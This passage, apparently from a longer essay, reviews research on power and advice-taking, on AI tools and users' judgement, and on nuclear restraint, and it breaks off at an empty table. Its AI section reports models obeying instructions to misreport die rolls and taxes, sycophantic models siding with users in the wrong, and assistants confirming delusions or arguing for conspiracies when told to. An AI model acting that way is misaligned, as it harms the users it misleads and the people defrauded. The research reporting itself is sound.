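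Reducing the weight people give to another person's estimate from 0.26 to 0.19 would do limited damage to a single estimate. If two people's estimates are equally good and their errors are independent, giving the other person's estimate a weight of w multiplies the average squared error by (1 − w)² + w². A weight of 0.5 reduces the typical (root-mean-square) error by 29%, a weight of 0.26 by 22%, and a weight of 0.19 by 17%. By this calculation, power reduced the improvement by about five percentage points, while the control group was already seven points below the improvement it would have got from weighting both estimates equally.

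Only the tuition experiment could test whether power makes people less accurate, because in the other experiments anyone who took more advice automatically got closer to the truth. The students who had written about power were off by $10,015 on average, compared with $8,748 for the other students. If power made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this big about 9% of the time (p = .086). That is above the usual 5% cutoff for statistical significance, but See and colleagues still call the difference significant in their discussion.

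A second comparison gave a clearer result. See and colleagues calculated how accurate each group would have been if its members had always moved their estimates halfway towards the advice. The powerful group did $1,542 worse than that and the other group only $498 worse, a difference that chance would rarely produce (p = .013). This gives the last step of the mechanism some support, but only from one experiment on 126 students.

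Tost, Gino and Larrick (2012), in *Power, Competitiveness, and Advice Taking*, reported that most people give experts' advice more weight than novices' but that people who feel powerful discount both equally. They suggested that powerful people see experts as rivals. When they led powerful participants to feel cooperative towards their advisers, these participants gave experts more weight than novices.

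This result would be important to anyone worried about leaders, but it needs independent confirmation. In 2023, Harvard investigators concluded that Francesca Gino, one of the three researchers, had committed misconduct in four other papers. Gino denies this. Harvard revoked her tenure in 2025.

### Power as responsibility or as opportunity

Jonas thought that power creates duties, but powerful people do not always see it that way. A manager may think mainly about what her job allows her to do, or about what it obliges her to do. In *Whether Power Holders Construe Their Power as Responsibility or Opportunity*, De Wit, Scheepers and colleagues (2017) tested whether this difference affects how much advice people take.

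They first surveyed 49 supervisors in Australia, Malaysia and Israel and asked 54 of their subordinates how well the supervisors took advice. How supervisors saw their power made no difference overall, but among those who felt they had a lot of it, the ones who saw it as a responsibility took more advice. Feeling powerful was linked to taking less advice only among supervisors who saw their power as an opportunity. This interaction accounted for about 5% of the differences in advice-taking. The analysis used 12 variables to explain the ratings of only 49 people, so the result could easily change in a new sample.

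In the second study, De Wit and colleagues analysed an experiment with 199 managers and other people in charge of staff, recruited in Chile and the Netherlands. Participants estimated the cost of a Caribbean holiday, some office furniture and an American business degree. Each then wrote about a time when their power at work had felt like a responsibility, a time when it had given them opportunities, or their last working day. Finally, they saw estimates that supposedly came from experts, such as a travel company employee.

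Managers who had written about responsibility gave this advice an average weight of 0.47, against 0.35 for those who had written about opportunity. The effect size (d) was 0.43 standard deviations. Managers who had written about their last working day gave it an average weight of 0.39, which did not differ significantly from that of either other group.

In the third study, 72 students each became "team captain", supposedly because they had done well on a first task. The researchers told some captains that they had the opportunity to make the final decision and divide any bonus, and told others that they were responsible for doing so. A teammate, who was working for the researchers, then gave her advice and her reasons by video. Captains who were told they were responsible gave her advice a weight of 0.75, compared with 0.64 for those told they had the opportunity (d = 0.66).

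Combining the three studies gives an effect size of 0.45, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.18 to 0.71. If that estimate is right, there is about a 62% chance that a randomly chosen person who sees power as a responsibility will take more advice than a randomly chosen person who sees it as an opportunity. The chance would be 50% if the difference in outlook had no effect.

De Wit and colleagues expected responsibility to work by making people less sure of themselves, as the mechanism in See and colleagues' paper would suggest. But it did not change people's confidence in either experiment. Instead, captains given the responsibility wording thought the advice was more valuable. They said so after making their final estimates, though, so some may have called the advice valuable because they had already followed it.

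The advice in both experiments was correct, so taking more of it was bound to help. Neither experiment tested whether a sense of responsibility helps people reject bad advice, and a leader who feels heavily responsible might follow a confident but mistaken adviser. The students' answers to a follow-up questionnaire also suggest that the wording only slightly changed how they saw their role. Still, these results give some reason to think that power need not make people ignore advice, and that how organisations describe a job may matter.

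### Whether remembering power is like having it

See and colleagues' two experiments and De Wit and colleagues' study of managers all relied on a short writing task. The method is popular because it is cheap and raises few ethical problems. In *How Power Affects People*, Guinote (2017) reviewed this and other methods, such as assigning people to play managers and subordinates, and judged that they generally have similar effects.

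See and colleagues checked that their task worked by asking how powerful the remembered situation had made people feel. Someone could truthfully report having felt powerful when running a student society without feeling any more powerful during the experiment. Writing about being in charge might also remind people of a time when they were competent, which could raise their confidence for reasons that have little to do with power.

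Imada, Hopthrow and Zibell (2023), in *Does the Sense of Power Influence Reputational Concern?*, ran three preregistered tests of whether power makes people care less about their reputation. They published their hypotheses and plans before collecting data, which makes it harder to pick whichever analysis happens to give a result. They asked people how powerful they felt after the task.

In the first test, 283 students wrote about having power, lacking it, or an ordinary social interaction. Their average sense of power was 4.50, 4.64 and 4.52 respectively on a seven-point scale, so those who had written about having power felt, if anything, slightly less powerful than the rest. The second test used another common method, in which people fill in the missing letters of words such as "controlling" or "obedient", and it made no difference either.

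For the third test, Imada and colleagues asked more detailed questions about the remembered event, allowed more time, and asked how powerful people currently felt. Remembering a time when they had power now raised people's average sense of power to 4.77, compared with 4.37 in the control group. Remembering a lack of power still had no significant effect. The increase did not change how much people cared about their reputation, which was the effect Imada and colleagues had set out to test. They also cite an earlier preregistered study by Heller and Ullrich (2017) in which the writing task failed.

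These tests did not measure advice-taking, so they do not directly contradict See and colleagues. But they cast doubt on the assumption that a few minutes of writing reliably makes people feel powerful. Imada and colleagues call for a systematic review, partly to find out how many unsuccessful experiments have gone unpublished.

### The defence based on ease of recall

*Ease of Retrieval Moderates the Effects of Power* (Lammers, Dubois and colleagues, 2017) had already suggested why the writing task sometimes fails. People who easily remember having power may conclude that they are powerful, while those who have to search their memory for an example may conclude that they are not. The idea comes from an experiment in which people who had to list 12 examples of their own assertiveness considered themselves less assertive than people who had to list six.

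In Lammers and colleagues' first experiment, 97 Americans wrote about having or lacking power and then rated how confident they felt. Writing about having power raised confidence by 1.17 points on a seven-point scale among people who found the memory easy to retrieve, and had almost no effect among those who found it hard. The next two experiments had similar results. One asked how quickly people would move out if their landlord told them to leave, and the other asked whether it was acceptable to break the speed limit when late for an appointment. In the fourth, the researchers varied the difficulty themselves by asking for either two examples or eight, and difficulty again weakened the effect.

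The defence involves a large concession, because power had no significant effect on the average participant in the landlord and speeding experiments. An effect appeared only when Lammers and colleagues separated people by ease of recall. They recognise that people who easily remember having power may also have it often. If so, the memory task partly picks out people who were already different.

Imada and colleagues looked for the same pattern in their third test. Their participants found the task about as easy as participants in Lammers and colleagues' first experiment did, but ease of recall made no difference to how powerful the task made them feel. Ease was statistically related to the effect on reputation, but the groups did not differ significantly at low, average or high levels of ease. Ease of recall may explain some of the method's failures, but it does not make the method reliable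 in general.

This criticism applies less to De Wit and colleagues' last study, because the students in it had an actual role with a small amount of authority. A better experiment would give people real power over others and vary how much they had.

### Leaders with real power

In *Leader Corruption Depends on Power and Testosterone* (2015), Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues made some participants leaders and let them decide how much real money they and their followers would receive. Leaders could benefit the group, or they could take more for themselves and reduce the group's total. The researchers varied how many followers each leader had and how much freedom the leader had to choose.

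In the first study, with 478 participants, leaders with more followers or more freedom were more likely to enrich themselves at the group's expense. A second study followed 240 participants over repeated decisions and measured their testosterone. Leaders who had both a lot of power and high initial testosterone behaved worst. People who scored well on honesty behaved better at first, but their honesty did not protect them from the effect of power over time.

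This experiment avoids the problem with the writing task, and it tests something closer to what worried Russell and Bradley. Unlike a leader who misjudges a jar of coins for lack of good information, one who takes money from the group knows what he is doing and lacks responsibility. The result about honesty also suggests that choosing honest leaders would not be enough to solve the problem. But the leaders were anonymous, faced no elections, courts or journalists, and had only modest sums to divide.

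Evidence from real organisations is harder to interpret. Adams, Almeida and Ferreira (2005), in *Powerful CEOs and Their Impact on Corporate Performance*, found that share returns varied more at companies whose chief executives had more control over decisions. We would expect this if fewer people could talk such executives out of their ideas, good or bad, but the finding does not show that their judgement was worse. The returns may also have varied more because companies in unpredictable industries choose to give one person more control.

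Sheffer, Loewen and colleagues (2018), in *Nonrepresentative Representatives*, gave politicians in Belgium, Canada and Israel the same hypothetical decisions as members of the public. The politicians were more inclined than the public to keep investing in a failing project because they had already spent money on it. Holding office may have made them this way, perhaps because voters punish politicians who admit mistakes. Or stubborn people may be more likely to win elections.

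### From students and managers to heads of companies and states

None of these experiments included the head of a leading AI company or a national leader. Such people have held power for years, while the participants held it for minutes. The effect might build up as colleagues defer to them and early successes make them surer of themselves, or it might fade as they get used to the position and learn from the times they wrongly ignored advice.

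People who rise to power are also unusual to begin with. Guinote describes them as already tending to pursue their goals in the assertive way that powerful people do. A chief executive who ignores a warning may therefore have ignored warnings long before gaining power. If so, companies would do better to change how they select leaders than to worry about how the job affects them.

Some leaders have good reason to give advice little weight. The advantage of moving halfway towards an adviser's view depends on not knowing who is better informed, and a founder who has built AI systems for 15 years may know far more about them than most advisers do. But the founder must also decide questions of war, employment and international politics. Being right about one subject could make someone too confident about the others.

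The advisers in the experiments also had nothing to fear from the person they were advising, while an employee may keep quiet about a danger because the boss controls her salary. Leaders could then make bad decisions even if they followed all the advice they received. Caulaincourt did speak frankly to Napoleon, who ignored him, as See and colleagues' mechanism would predict. But people remember that conversation because the invasion failed, and anyone can find similar stories about leaders who were right to ignore their advisers.

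The kind of power may matter too. In *A two-factor scale of perceived power*, Kim and May (2025) distinguish power over others, such as being able to give orders, from personal power, the ability to resist other people's influence and run one's own life. Across 2,430 Americans, the two correlated at only 0.17. Many experiments mix them up. The writing task, for instance, usually compares having power over someone else with being under someone else's control.

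Kim and May asked 202 people to imagine buying photo album software and to say how willing they would be to consult other customers' reviews. People with more power over others were slightly less willing, and people with more personal power were slightly more willing. Kim and May suggest that people who feel secure in their independence can listen to others without feeling they are giving up control.

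By Amodei's account, the head of an AI company has this unfavourable combination of great power over other people and little freedom to slow down while rivals are racing. This comparison deserves little weight, because the study found only weak links and did not vary anybody's power, and reading reviews of photo software is very different from consulting a safety team. The study also measured whether people look for advice, not whether they change their minds after getting it.

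Most of the experiments also concern questions with a correct answer. They test how well people use information, which is only part of wisdom, and provide little evidence about how power affects people's choice of goals. Deciding whether to release a dangerous AI model requires both using information and choosing goals. A national leader in a nuclear crisis must also do both, and may have only minutes to consult anyone.

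We therefore cannot tell from these results how much power worsens the judgement of a chief executive or president, or even whether it does. The experiments do give some reason to doubt that people automatically become more careful as they gain power. Leaders would need good ways of using advice even if power had no effect on them, because people with no special power also make too little use of it.

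## What AI tools do to their users' judgement

AI assistants give ordinary people an adviser they can consult at any hour, and a good one can help them write a computer program or a legal letter that they could not have written alone. Koon (2025), in *Developing "Full Stack" Augmented Human Intelligence*, applies the wisdom gap to these users, arguing that people equipped with AI can change the world ever faster without a similar increase in wisdom. Koon offers this as a reason to build better tools but does not test it. Other researchers have tested parts of it, mostly with models that were one or two years old by December 2026.

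### Knowing how well one has done

In *Performance and Metacognition Disconnect when Reasoning in Human-AI Interaction*, Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024) asked 246 people in the United States to solve 20 logic problems from the entrance exam for American law schools, and required them to consult ChatGPT (GPT-4o) at least once about each problem. On average, participants got 13.0 right but thought they had got 16.5 right. A large sample who had done the same problems without AI in an earlier study averaged 9.5.

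People often overrate themselves even without AI, so a second study, with 452 participants, included a group who worked without it. Fernandes and colleagues also promised everyone a bonus for accurately estimating their own performance, in case people in the first study had not put any thought into their estimates.

| Second study | Correct answers out of 20 | Participants' own estimate | Overestimate |
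|---|---|---|---|
| With ChatGPT | 13.3 | 17.1 | 3.8 |
| Without AI | 9.7 | 13.6 | 3.9 |

ChatGPT improved people's answers, but how much they overestimated their performance stayed about the same. The paper's later title, *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser*, is therefore accurate, but the result does not show that AI made anyone less wise.

The results look slightly worse for ChatGPT users when we count mistakes. People working alone got about ten problems wrong but thought they had missed about six. ChatGPT users got nearly seven wrong but thought they had missed about three. Both groups were unaware of about four mistakes, which was more than half of the ChatGPT users' total and less than 40% of the other group's.

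Part of the trouble may be that people overrated ChatGPT. After the first study, participants guessed that it would have got 17.7 problems right on its own, but it averaged 13.7. Anyone who believed this and copied its answers would expect a high score, and 59% of participants described relying on it heavily, typically by pasting in the question and accepting the reply. By contrast, people usually give too little weight to human advisers' estimates.

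In both studies, people who claimed more technical knowledge of AI overestimated their scores slightly more (a correlation of about 0.2). But they rated their own knowledge, so perhaps people who overrate their knowledge also overrate their scores.

*A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (2026) makes the stronger claim that heavy or unreflective use of AI erodes people's ability to monitor their own thinking. Difficulty normally prompts people to slow down and check, and a fluent, instant answer removes that prompt. The claim is plausible, but Fernandes and colleagues' second study does not support it, at least for a session under an hour.

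AI users are not always overconfident. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) describes a trial with 704 participants in which people underestimated their scores on a six-question test. The average error was 0.9 questions in the group without AI and 0.5 in the group with ordinary AI assistance, but the trial's five groups did not differ significantly. The test may have been too easy to reveal overconfidence, since nobody with full marks can overestimate their score. In the group without AI, 64 of the 146 people got every question right or every question wrong.

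### Letting a machine do the cheating

People can also use AI to act for them, which raises a question about responsibility. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) studied such delegation with a standard test of honesty. Participants saw ten rolls of a die and earned one cent for each point they reported. An honest person would have earned 35 cents, and someone who always reported a six, 60 cents.

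In the first study, 597 Americans either reported the rolls themselves or instructed a simple computer program to report for them. Some wrote a rule for each number, such as "if the die shows 2, report 2". Others chose one of three sets of examples for the program to learn from, or set a dial with seven positions from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit". A second study, in which 801 people could choose whether to delegate, gave very similar results.

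| How participants reported the rolls | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Themselves | 95% |
| By writing rules for the program | about 75% |
| By choosing examples for it to learn from | about 50% |
| By setting a goal on the dial | about 15% |

Köbis and colleagues explain this by most people's dislike of seeing themselves as cheats. Someone who writes "if the die shows 2, report 6" can hardly avoid seeing that they are cheating, but someone who turns a dial towards profit never has to say how the program should make the money. The explanation is incomplete, because even the people who wrote rules were less honest than those who reported for themselves, which the researchers had not expected.

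The figure for the dial exaggerates how many people set out to cheat. Only one of its seven positions counted as honest, so someone choosing at random would have counted as honest 14% of the time, almost exactly the observed rate. Some participants may have set the dial in the middle because they were unsure what it did. The main results also held when Köbis and colleagues analysed the numbers reported, but setting the dial in the middle inflates those too. Still, the honest setting was clearly labelled, and most people didn't choose it.

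Most people now instruct AI in ordinary language. In a study closer to this everyday use, Köbis and colleagues asked 390 people to write instructions for the same task, for both a human agent and an AI model. By the participants' own account, about 25% of the instructions asked for some cheating, and they did not ask the AI for significantly more cheating than the human. In a similar experiment about declaring income for tax, people wanted an AI model to declare 83% of their earnings and a human agent to declare 85%. The temptation therefore seems to come mainly from being able to give vague orders, and much less from giving them to a machine.

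The agents' behaviour differed far more than the instructions they received. When told to cheat fully on the die rolls, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied 98% of the time and Llama 3.3 79% of the time. In the tax experiment, the models complied with about 60% of such requests. Human agents obeyed only about 25% to 40% of them across the two experiments, although they earned more by obeying. With these models, a dishonest boss no longer has to find a willing human subordinate.

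A general reminder about honesty did little to stop the newer models from misreporting the die. The most effective remedy was a sentence at the end of the user's instructions that explicitly prohibited it. This would be hard in practice, because somebody would have to write such a sentence for every kind of task.

Delegation can also make people behave better. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* reports this effect in a game where players must pool enough money to avoid a loss that would hit all of them. One possible reason is that a player who instructs an agent in advance cannot be tempted to hold money back halfway through. The die-roll task had no shared loss to avoid, and delegating made it easier to be vague about a lie.

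### Being told one is right

AI models trained to please their users tend towards sycophancy. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, measured how common it was in 11 models, including GPT-4o and versions of Claude, Gemini, Llama and DeepSeek. The models endorsed what users had done or planned to do 49% more often than people did. One comparison used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and readers vote on who behaved badly. Readers had judged the poster to be in the wrong in every case, but the models sided with the poster 51% of the time.

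Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two, participants imagined being in a conflict where forum readers had blamed the person in their position, and read a reply that either approved or disapproved of what they had done. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives for eight rounds with an AI model that the researchers had set up to be either flattering or critical.

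| Experiment | Certainty of being right | Willingness to repair the conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, varying how human the reply sounded | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined conflict, varying whether the reply supposedly came from a person or an AI | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Real conflict, live conversation | +1.04 | −0.49 |

The numbers are differences between the flattered and criticised groups on seven-point scales. The effect was smaller but still clear when people discussed their own lives. Participants also wrote letters to the other person in the conflict. Of those who had received criticism, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received approval.

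The flattering replies were less likely to mention the other person or consider that person's point of view. This bears directly on wisdom as psychologists measure it, because people reason more wisely about their own problems when they look at them as an outsider would. Getting an outside view is one of the main reasons to ask for advice, and an adviser who only repeats the user's side doesn't provide one.

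Participants trusted a reply less when they were told it came from an AI than when they thought a person had written it, but it changed their judgement just as much. Some called the flattering model "objective" or "fair", and the effect on judgement was stronger among those who thought the adviser was objective.

The experiments had no neutral condition, because Cheng and colleagues found that people often took neutral replies as approval. We therefore cannot tell how much of the difference comes from flattery making people surer of themselves and how much from criticism making them less sure. In the live conversations, nobody knew who had been at fault. Some participants may have been right to feel certain, and a model that criticised them would have misled them. The experiments with imagined conflicts are better evidence of bad judgement, since other people had already considered those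 cases and blamed the user.

### How often people hand over their judgement

Experiments show how AI tools can affect their users' judgement, but not how often they do. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of such effects in about 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. About 60% of them used Claude Sonnet 4.5. Mrinank Sharma, the first author, later resigned from Anthropic.

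To protect people's privacy, the researchers used other Claude models to classify the conversations instead of reading them themselves. They looked for conversations that could lead users to hold false beliefs, make moral judgements that are not really their own, or act in ways that do not fit their values. Anthropic reports the rates of severe cases.

| Risk to the user | Example of a severe case | Rate |
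|---|---|---|
| False beliefs | The AI confirms a delusion about a government plot | 1 in 1,300 conversations |
| Borrowed moral judgements | The user trusts only the AI's ethical guidance | 1 in 2,100 |
| Borrowed decisions | The user leaves many decisions in different areas of life to the AI | 1 in 6,000 |

Mild cases were much more common, between 1 in 50 and 1 in 70 conversations for each type, but many of these are harmless. For example, a conversation counts as a mild case if someone asks whether to send a message now and then makes up their own mind.

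Moderate and severe cases made up roughly 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle but less than 1% of those about software. The AI most often encouraged false beliefs by agreeing with what the user already thought, and it seldom invented falsehoods. Users usually asked for the moral verdicts and ready-made messages they received, and rarely argued with them.

These rates measure only a risk, because the researchers could not see what people did next. But in about five conversations in 10,000, users appeared to have adopted a false belief and acted on it, for instance by ending a relationship or confronting supposed conspirators. In about two in 10,000, users regretted something they had done on the AI's advice. Some had sent messages that Claude wrote for them and later said things like "it wasn't me". The true rates are probably higher, since people who regret following advice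 may never tell the AI.

Severe cases are rare, but at the same rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 a day of the first type alone. The study has no comparison group, so we don't know how many of these people would have held the same beliefs without AI. A person convinced that the neighbours are spying on them might have found agreement on an internet forum, and others might have asked a fortune-teller what to do about their marriage.

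Sharma and colleagues also found that moderate and severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, especially after May 2025, in conversations that users had chosen to rate. The increase could reflect changes in the models, in who sent feedback, or in how much people trusted AI, and the researchers do not claim to know which.

They do not think all dependence is harmful. Sailors who use satellite navigation may forget how to steer by the stars, but they still know where they are and where they want to go. Losing a skill matters more if people need it to see their situation accurately or to act on their own values.

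### Trials in which AI improved judgement

Several large experiments suggest instead that AI tools can improve their users' judgement. In *AI-Augmented Predictions*, a 2024 paper, Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues asked 991 people to forecast six future events. Some could consult a version of GPT-4 that the researchers had told to reason like an expert forecaster. A control group had an older model that gave no forecasts. People with the GPT-4 assistant were roughly a quarter more accurate than the control group.

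A third group had an assistant that was designed to be overconfident and to ignore how often similar events had happened. It improved forecasts about as much as the good assistant did. When one question with unusual results was left out, the improvement was 41% with the good assistant and 29% with the overconfident one. Perhaps even the overconfident assistant supplied facts that people lacked. The trial shows that AI can make people's forecasts more accurate, but not that people learned to tell good advice from bad.

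In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand tested whether AI could correct false beliefs. More than 2,000 Americans described a conspiracy theory they believed and their reasons for believing it. GPT-4 Turbo then argued against those reasons over three rounds of conversation. Belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. A professional fact-checker examined 128 of the AI's claims and judged 127 true and one misleading.

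People can use the same persuasive ability to spread false beliefs. In early 2026, Costello and colleagues reported that GPT-4o could raise people's belief in conspiracy theories about as much as lower it, depending on which side the researchers told the model to argue. Telling it to use only accurate information greatly weakened its case for the conspiracies. A persuasive model therefore improves its users' judgement only if somebody makes it use accurate information.

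AI has also helped groups to agree. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024) describes a system built by Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind. It reads a small group's opinions on a divisive political question, drafts a statement they might all accept, and revises it after they criticise it. British participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and the groups were less divided afterwards. This is not evidence that their views became more accurate, because a group can agree on something false. But wisdom researchers do score people on considering others' views and looking for compromise.

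The broadest evidence comes from a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but worse than the better of the two alone. Combining them usually helped when people were better than the AI at the task, but when the AI was better, people tended to worsen its results by overruling it at the wrong times. Fernandes and colleagues' participants also did slightly worse on average than ChatGPT alone. Most of the 106 experiments predate ChatGPT and used AI that only gave a recommendation, so the averages may not apply to conversations with a modern assistant.

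The meta-analysis implies that as AI becomes better than people at more tasks, a person who checks its decisions may more often make them worse. This is awkward for anyone who relies on human judgement to keep AI safe. But the implication applies to tasks with a correct answer, and people may still be needed to decide what the AI should aim for.

### What the better designs have in common

In the clearest comparison of two designs, Hamsa Bastani and colleagues tested two GPT-4 tools for practising mathematics with nearly a thousand Turkish secondary-school pupils. One was an ordinary chatbot. The other was a tutor that gave hints teachers had helped to prepare and avoided revealing the answer. In practice sessions, the chatbot raised marks by 48% and the tutor by 127%. In a later exam without AI, pupils who had used the chatbot did 17% worse than pupils who had never had AI, while those who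 had used the tutor did about as well as the pupils without AI.

The chatbot and the tutor used the same underlying model, so the harm came from how the pupils used it. The chatbot let them skip the thinking, and they lacked the skill when they needed it. The tutor avoided this harm, but although its pupils got much higher marks during practice, they were no better at mathematics without AI.

The other experiments fit a similar explanation. In the die-roll studies, people were more honest when they had to spell out what the program should do. In the conspiracy experiment, believers had to state their reasons, and the AI answered with facts they had not considered. A flattering assistant does not make users spell out their thinking and adds little to it. Koon proposes tools that supply information, questions and opposing views but leave the conclusion to the user. Such tools would suit decisions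 about values. They would suit factual questions less well if the AI is more accurate than the user, since the meta-analysis suggests that people often overrule it wrongly.

Prompting people to reflect is not a complete solution either. *Designing Against Deskilling* reports that feedback on people's own thinking led them to pass less of it to the AI, but did not make them significantly better at predicting their scores. In Fernandes and colleagues' second study, paying people for accuracy did not eliminate overconfidence. Neither study told people whether each of their answers was right, which would be a more direct way to teach them when to trust the AI.

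Developers also have a commercial reason to choose the worse designs. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, people rated the flattering replies 9% to 15% higher in quality and said they were about 13% more likely to return for similar advice. Sharma and colleagues found that users gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations with a moderate or severe risk to their judgement. Companies use such ratings to train their models, so they may unintentionally teach a model to flatter. But users sometimes prefer the better design. The British participants preferred DeepMind's system to a human mediator, although its statements had to take account of people who disagreed with them.

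## Have nuclear-armed states learned restraint?

People have had only a few years to get used to AI assistants, but governments have had nuclear weapons since 1945. If institutions grow more careful as their tools grow more dangerous, the change should be clearest in nuclear-armed states, which have had the most time and the strongest reason to make it. No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since the United States bombed Nagasaki. Goddard and Larkin's *Nuclear Shibboleths* quotes the economist Thomas Schelling as saying that the most spectacular event of the past half century was "one that did not occur". Political scientists disagree about how much good judgement contributed to this record.

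### Cautious leaders and careless organisations

The American political scientist Kenneth Waltz thought that nuclear weapons themselves make leaders careful. "Why fight if you can't win much and might lose everything?" he asked in *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons* (1981). He compared the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 with the Crimean War. In 1854 Britain and France expected an easy victory over Russia, so they acted hastily, with little information, and gave in to public enthusiasm for war. Kennedy and Khrushchev knew that a war over Cuba could destroy both their countries, and both drew back.

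Waltz's argument depends on deterrence, the discouraging of an attack by threatening to punish it. A state can deter its enemies if enough of its weapons would survive a first strike to hit back. Even a small chance of losing several cities outweighs almost anything an attacker could gain from a war, so retaliation doesn't have to be certain. Waltz therefore expected that a slow spread of nuclear weapons to more countries would make war less likely.

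Leaders need very little wisdom for deterrence to work, since anyone can see what a nuclear war would do. If Waltz is right, the long peace between nuclear powers supports the view that good incentives can replace good judgement.

The political scientist Scott Sagan replied that leaders don't handle the weapons themselves. In his chapter of *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons* (2003), a book he wrote with Waltz, he argued that large military organisations follow fixed routines, pursue their own interests and hide their mistakes, whatever their leaders intend. In 1962 the Kremlin wanted to keep its missiles in Cuba secret, but construction crews laid out the air defences in the same star-shaped pattern they used at home, and American analysts recognised it from photographs. The Soviet navy also gave away the position of a secret communications cable with a sign telling fishermen not to anchor there.

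Scott Sagan drew on the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued that serious accidents are inevitable in systems whose many parts affect each other in unplanned ways and which run so fast that there is little time to correct a fault. A nuclear arsenal on alert is such a system. Organisations could still learn from small failures, but commanders have an incentive to blame the operator instead of the procedure, which gives operators a reason not to report what went wrong.

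The two theories mostly address different dangers. Waltz could be right that leaders rarely choose nuclear war, and Scott Sagan could also be right that their organisations might start one by mistake.

### How states behave after they get the bomb

Waltz expected states to become cautious when they acquired nuclear weapons. Horowitz (2009), in *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons and International Conflict*, tested whether caution develops later, by accounting for how long each state had possessed the weapons. He studied militarised disputes, in which one state threatens, displays or uses force against another. States that had recently acquired nuclear weapons were significantly more likely to respond in kind when challenged, and other states were more likely to respond in kind to their challenges. The effect reversed as states possessed the weapons for longer.

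This is the best statistical evidence that nuclear states learn, but only about ten states have had nuclear weapons. A state's experience grows over time, so some of the apparent learning could be due to other changes, such as the end of the Cold War. A state's rivals may also have done part of the learning, by finding out which challenges were too dangerous to make or to answer.

A post on Good Authority, a website where political scientists write for the public, made a simpler comparison of nine countries up to 2001. China, France, India, Israel, Pakistan and the United Kingdom had fewer disputes per year after they got the bomb than before. The Soviet Union and South Africa had more, and the United States had no earlier period to compare. After adjusting for the size of each economy and for worldwide trends, nuclear weapons were associated with about half a dispute fewer per year. Chance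 could produce a result that large about 10% of the time, and the post advised against giving it much weight. The result does not contradict Horowitz, because a low average over several decades can hide a dangerous first few years.

Wars between nuclear states are so rare that statistical estimates about them can be badly wrong. Earlier work had implied that two nuclear-armed states were 2.7 million times less likely to fight a war than other pairs. In *Questioning the Effect of Nuclear Weapons on Conflict*, Bell and Miller (2015) used methods they considered more appropriate and found no significant difference.

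Restraint between nuclear states may also shift violence elsewhere. *Shadow Wars in the Shadow of the Bomb* (Atwell and Logan, 2026) found that pairs of nuclear states are significantly more likely to fight each other indirectly. During the Cold War, for example, the superpowers armed opposing sides in Angola and Afghanistan. A mathematical model in *Nuclear Stability and Conventional Conflict* (Trager, 2024) suggests that direct conventional war also becomes more likely when neither side has an incentive to use nuclear weapons first, because such a war looks less dangerous.

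Avey (2023) reviewed several books by sceptics who doubt that mutual deterrence reduces competition between nuclear powers. He argued that even on their account, the fear that a limited war could escalate unintentionally still restrains leaders.

### Learning through fear

That fear is the basis of the most detailed account of how leaders learn. Cohen (2015) argued in *Fear and Learning in Tehran* that new nuclear powers that want to change the territorial order try nuclear blackmail, cause a crisis, and become cautious only when their leader believes nuclear war is hours or days away. He relied on psychology experiments in which frightened people took fewer risks, provided they believed they had some control over the danger.

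The Soviet Union could reliably hit the United States with missiles from about 1959. Khrushchev threatened the West over Berlin and put missiles in Cuba. "It would have been insane not to have been scared," he said a few weeks after the Cuban crisis. He then stopped pressing his demands over Berlin and made concessions in talks on banning nuclear tests. China tested its first bomb in 1964. Five years later, after a border clash, Mao expected a Soviet nuclear attack and moved officials out of Beijing. He used no more force against the Soviet Union after that. Pakistan had nuclear weapons by about 1990. Its ruler, Pervez Musharraf, hardly slept during a confrontation with India in May 2002, and later approved secret talks on Kashmir.

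Cohen picked three cases that fit his pattern, and nobody can measure how frightened Mao was. He admits that American pressure on Musharraf after the attacks of September 2001 came at about the same time as Musharraf's fear, though he thinks the pressure achieved little. Critics also dispute the first half of the pattern. In 1999 Pakistani troops crossed into the Kargil district of Indian-held Kashmir, which Cohen treats as the behaviour of an inexperienced nuclear power. War on the Rocks' *Nuclear Weapons Did Not Embolden Pakistan* points out that Musharraf, who became army chief in October 1998, had wanted such an operation for years, and that earlier army chiefs or prime ministers had rejected it as too risky.

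The conflict between India and Pakistan has since tested whether the lesson lasts. In 2016 India answered a terrorist attack with raids just across the line that divides Kashmir. It sent aircraft into Pakistan in 2019 and struck much more widely in 2025. *Escalation Dynamics Under the Nuclear Shadow* notes that Pakistan's responses in 2019 and 2025 also grew in intensity. Both countries had held nuclear weapons for decades by then. It is unclear whether they have learned how far they can go without causing a nuclear war or only believe they have.

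Cohen's theory is not very comforting even if it is correct. He found that leaders learned restraint from their own crisis, and that neither history nor theory had been enough to teach them. If so, each new nuclear power would have to come close to disaster before it became careful. Tegmark thinks it is too risky to learn this way with the most dangerous technologies.

A research proposal published by the Stanton Foundation (2023) suggests, less hopefully, that the power of nuclear weapons changes the people in charge of foreign policy and makes them exaggerate threats. It is only a proposal, and the experiments on power and advice give it little support so far.

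### What governments changed after 1962

The Cuban missile crisis exposed problems that both superpowers needed to fix. Messages between Kennedy and Khrushchev took hours to arrive, and at the end the two leaders resorted to public radio broadcasts to save time.

| Change | Date | Time since the crisis |
|---|---|---|
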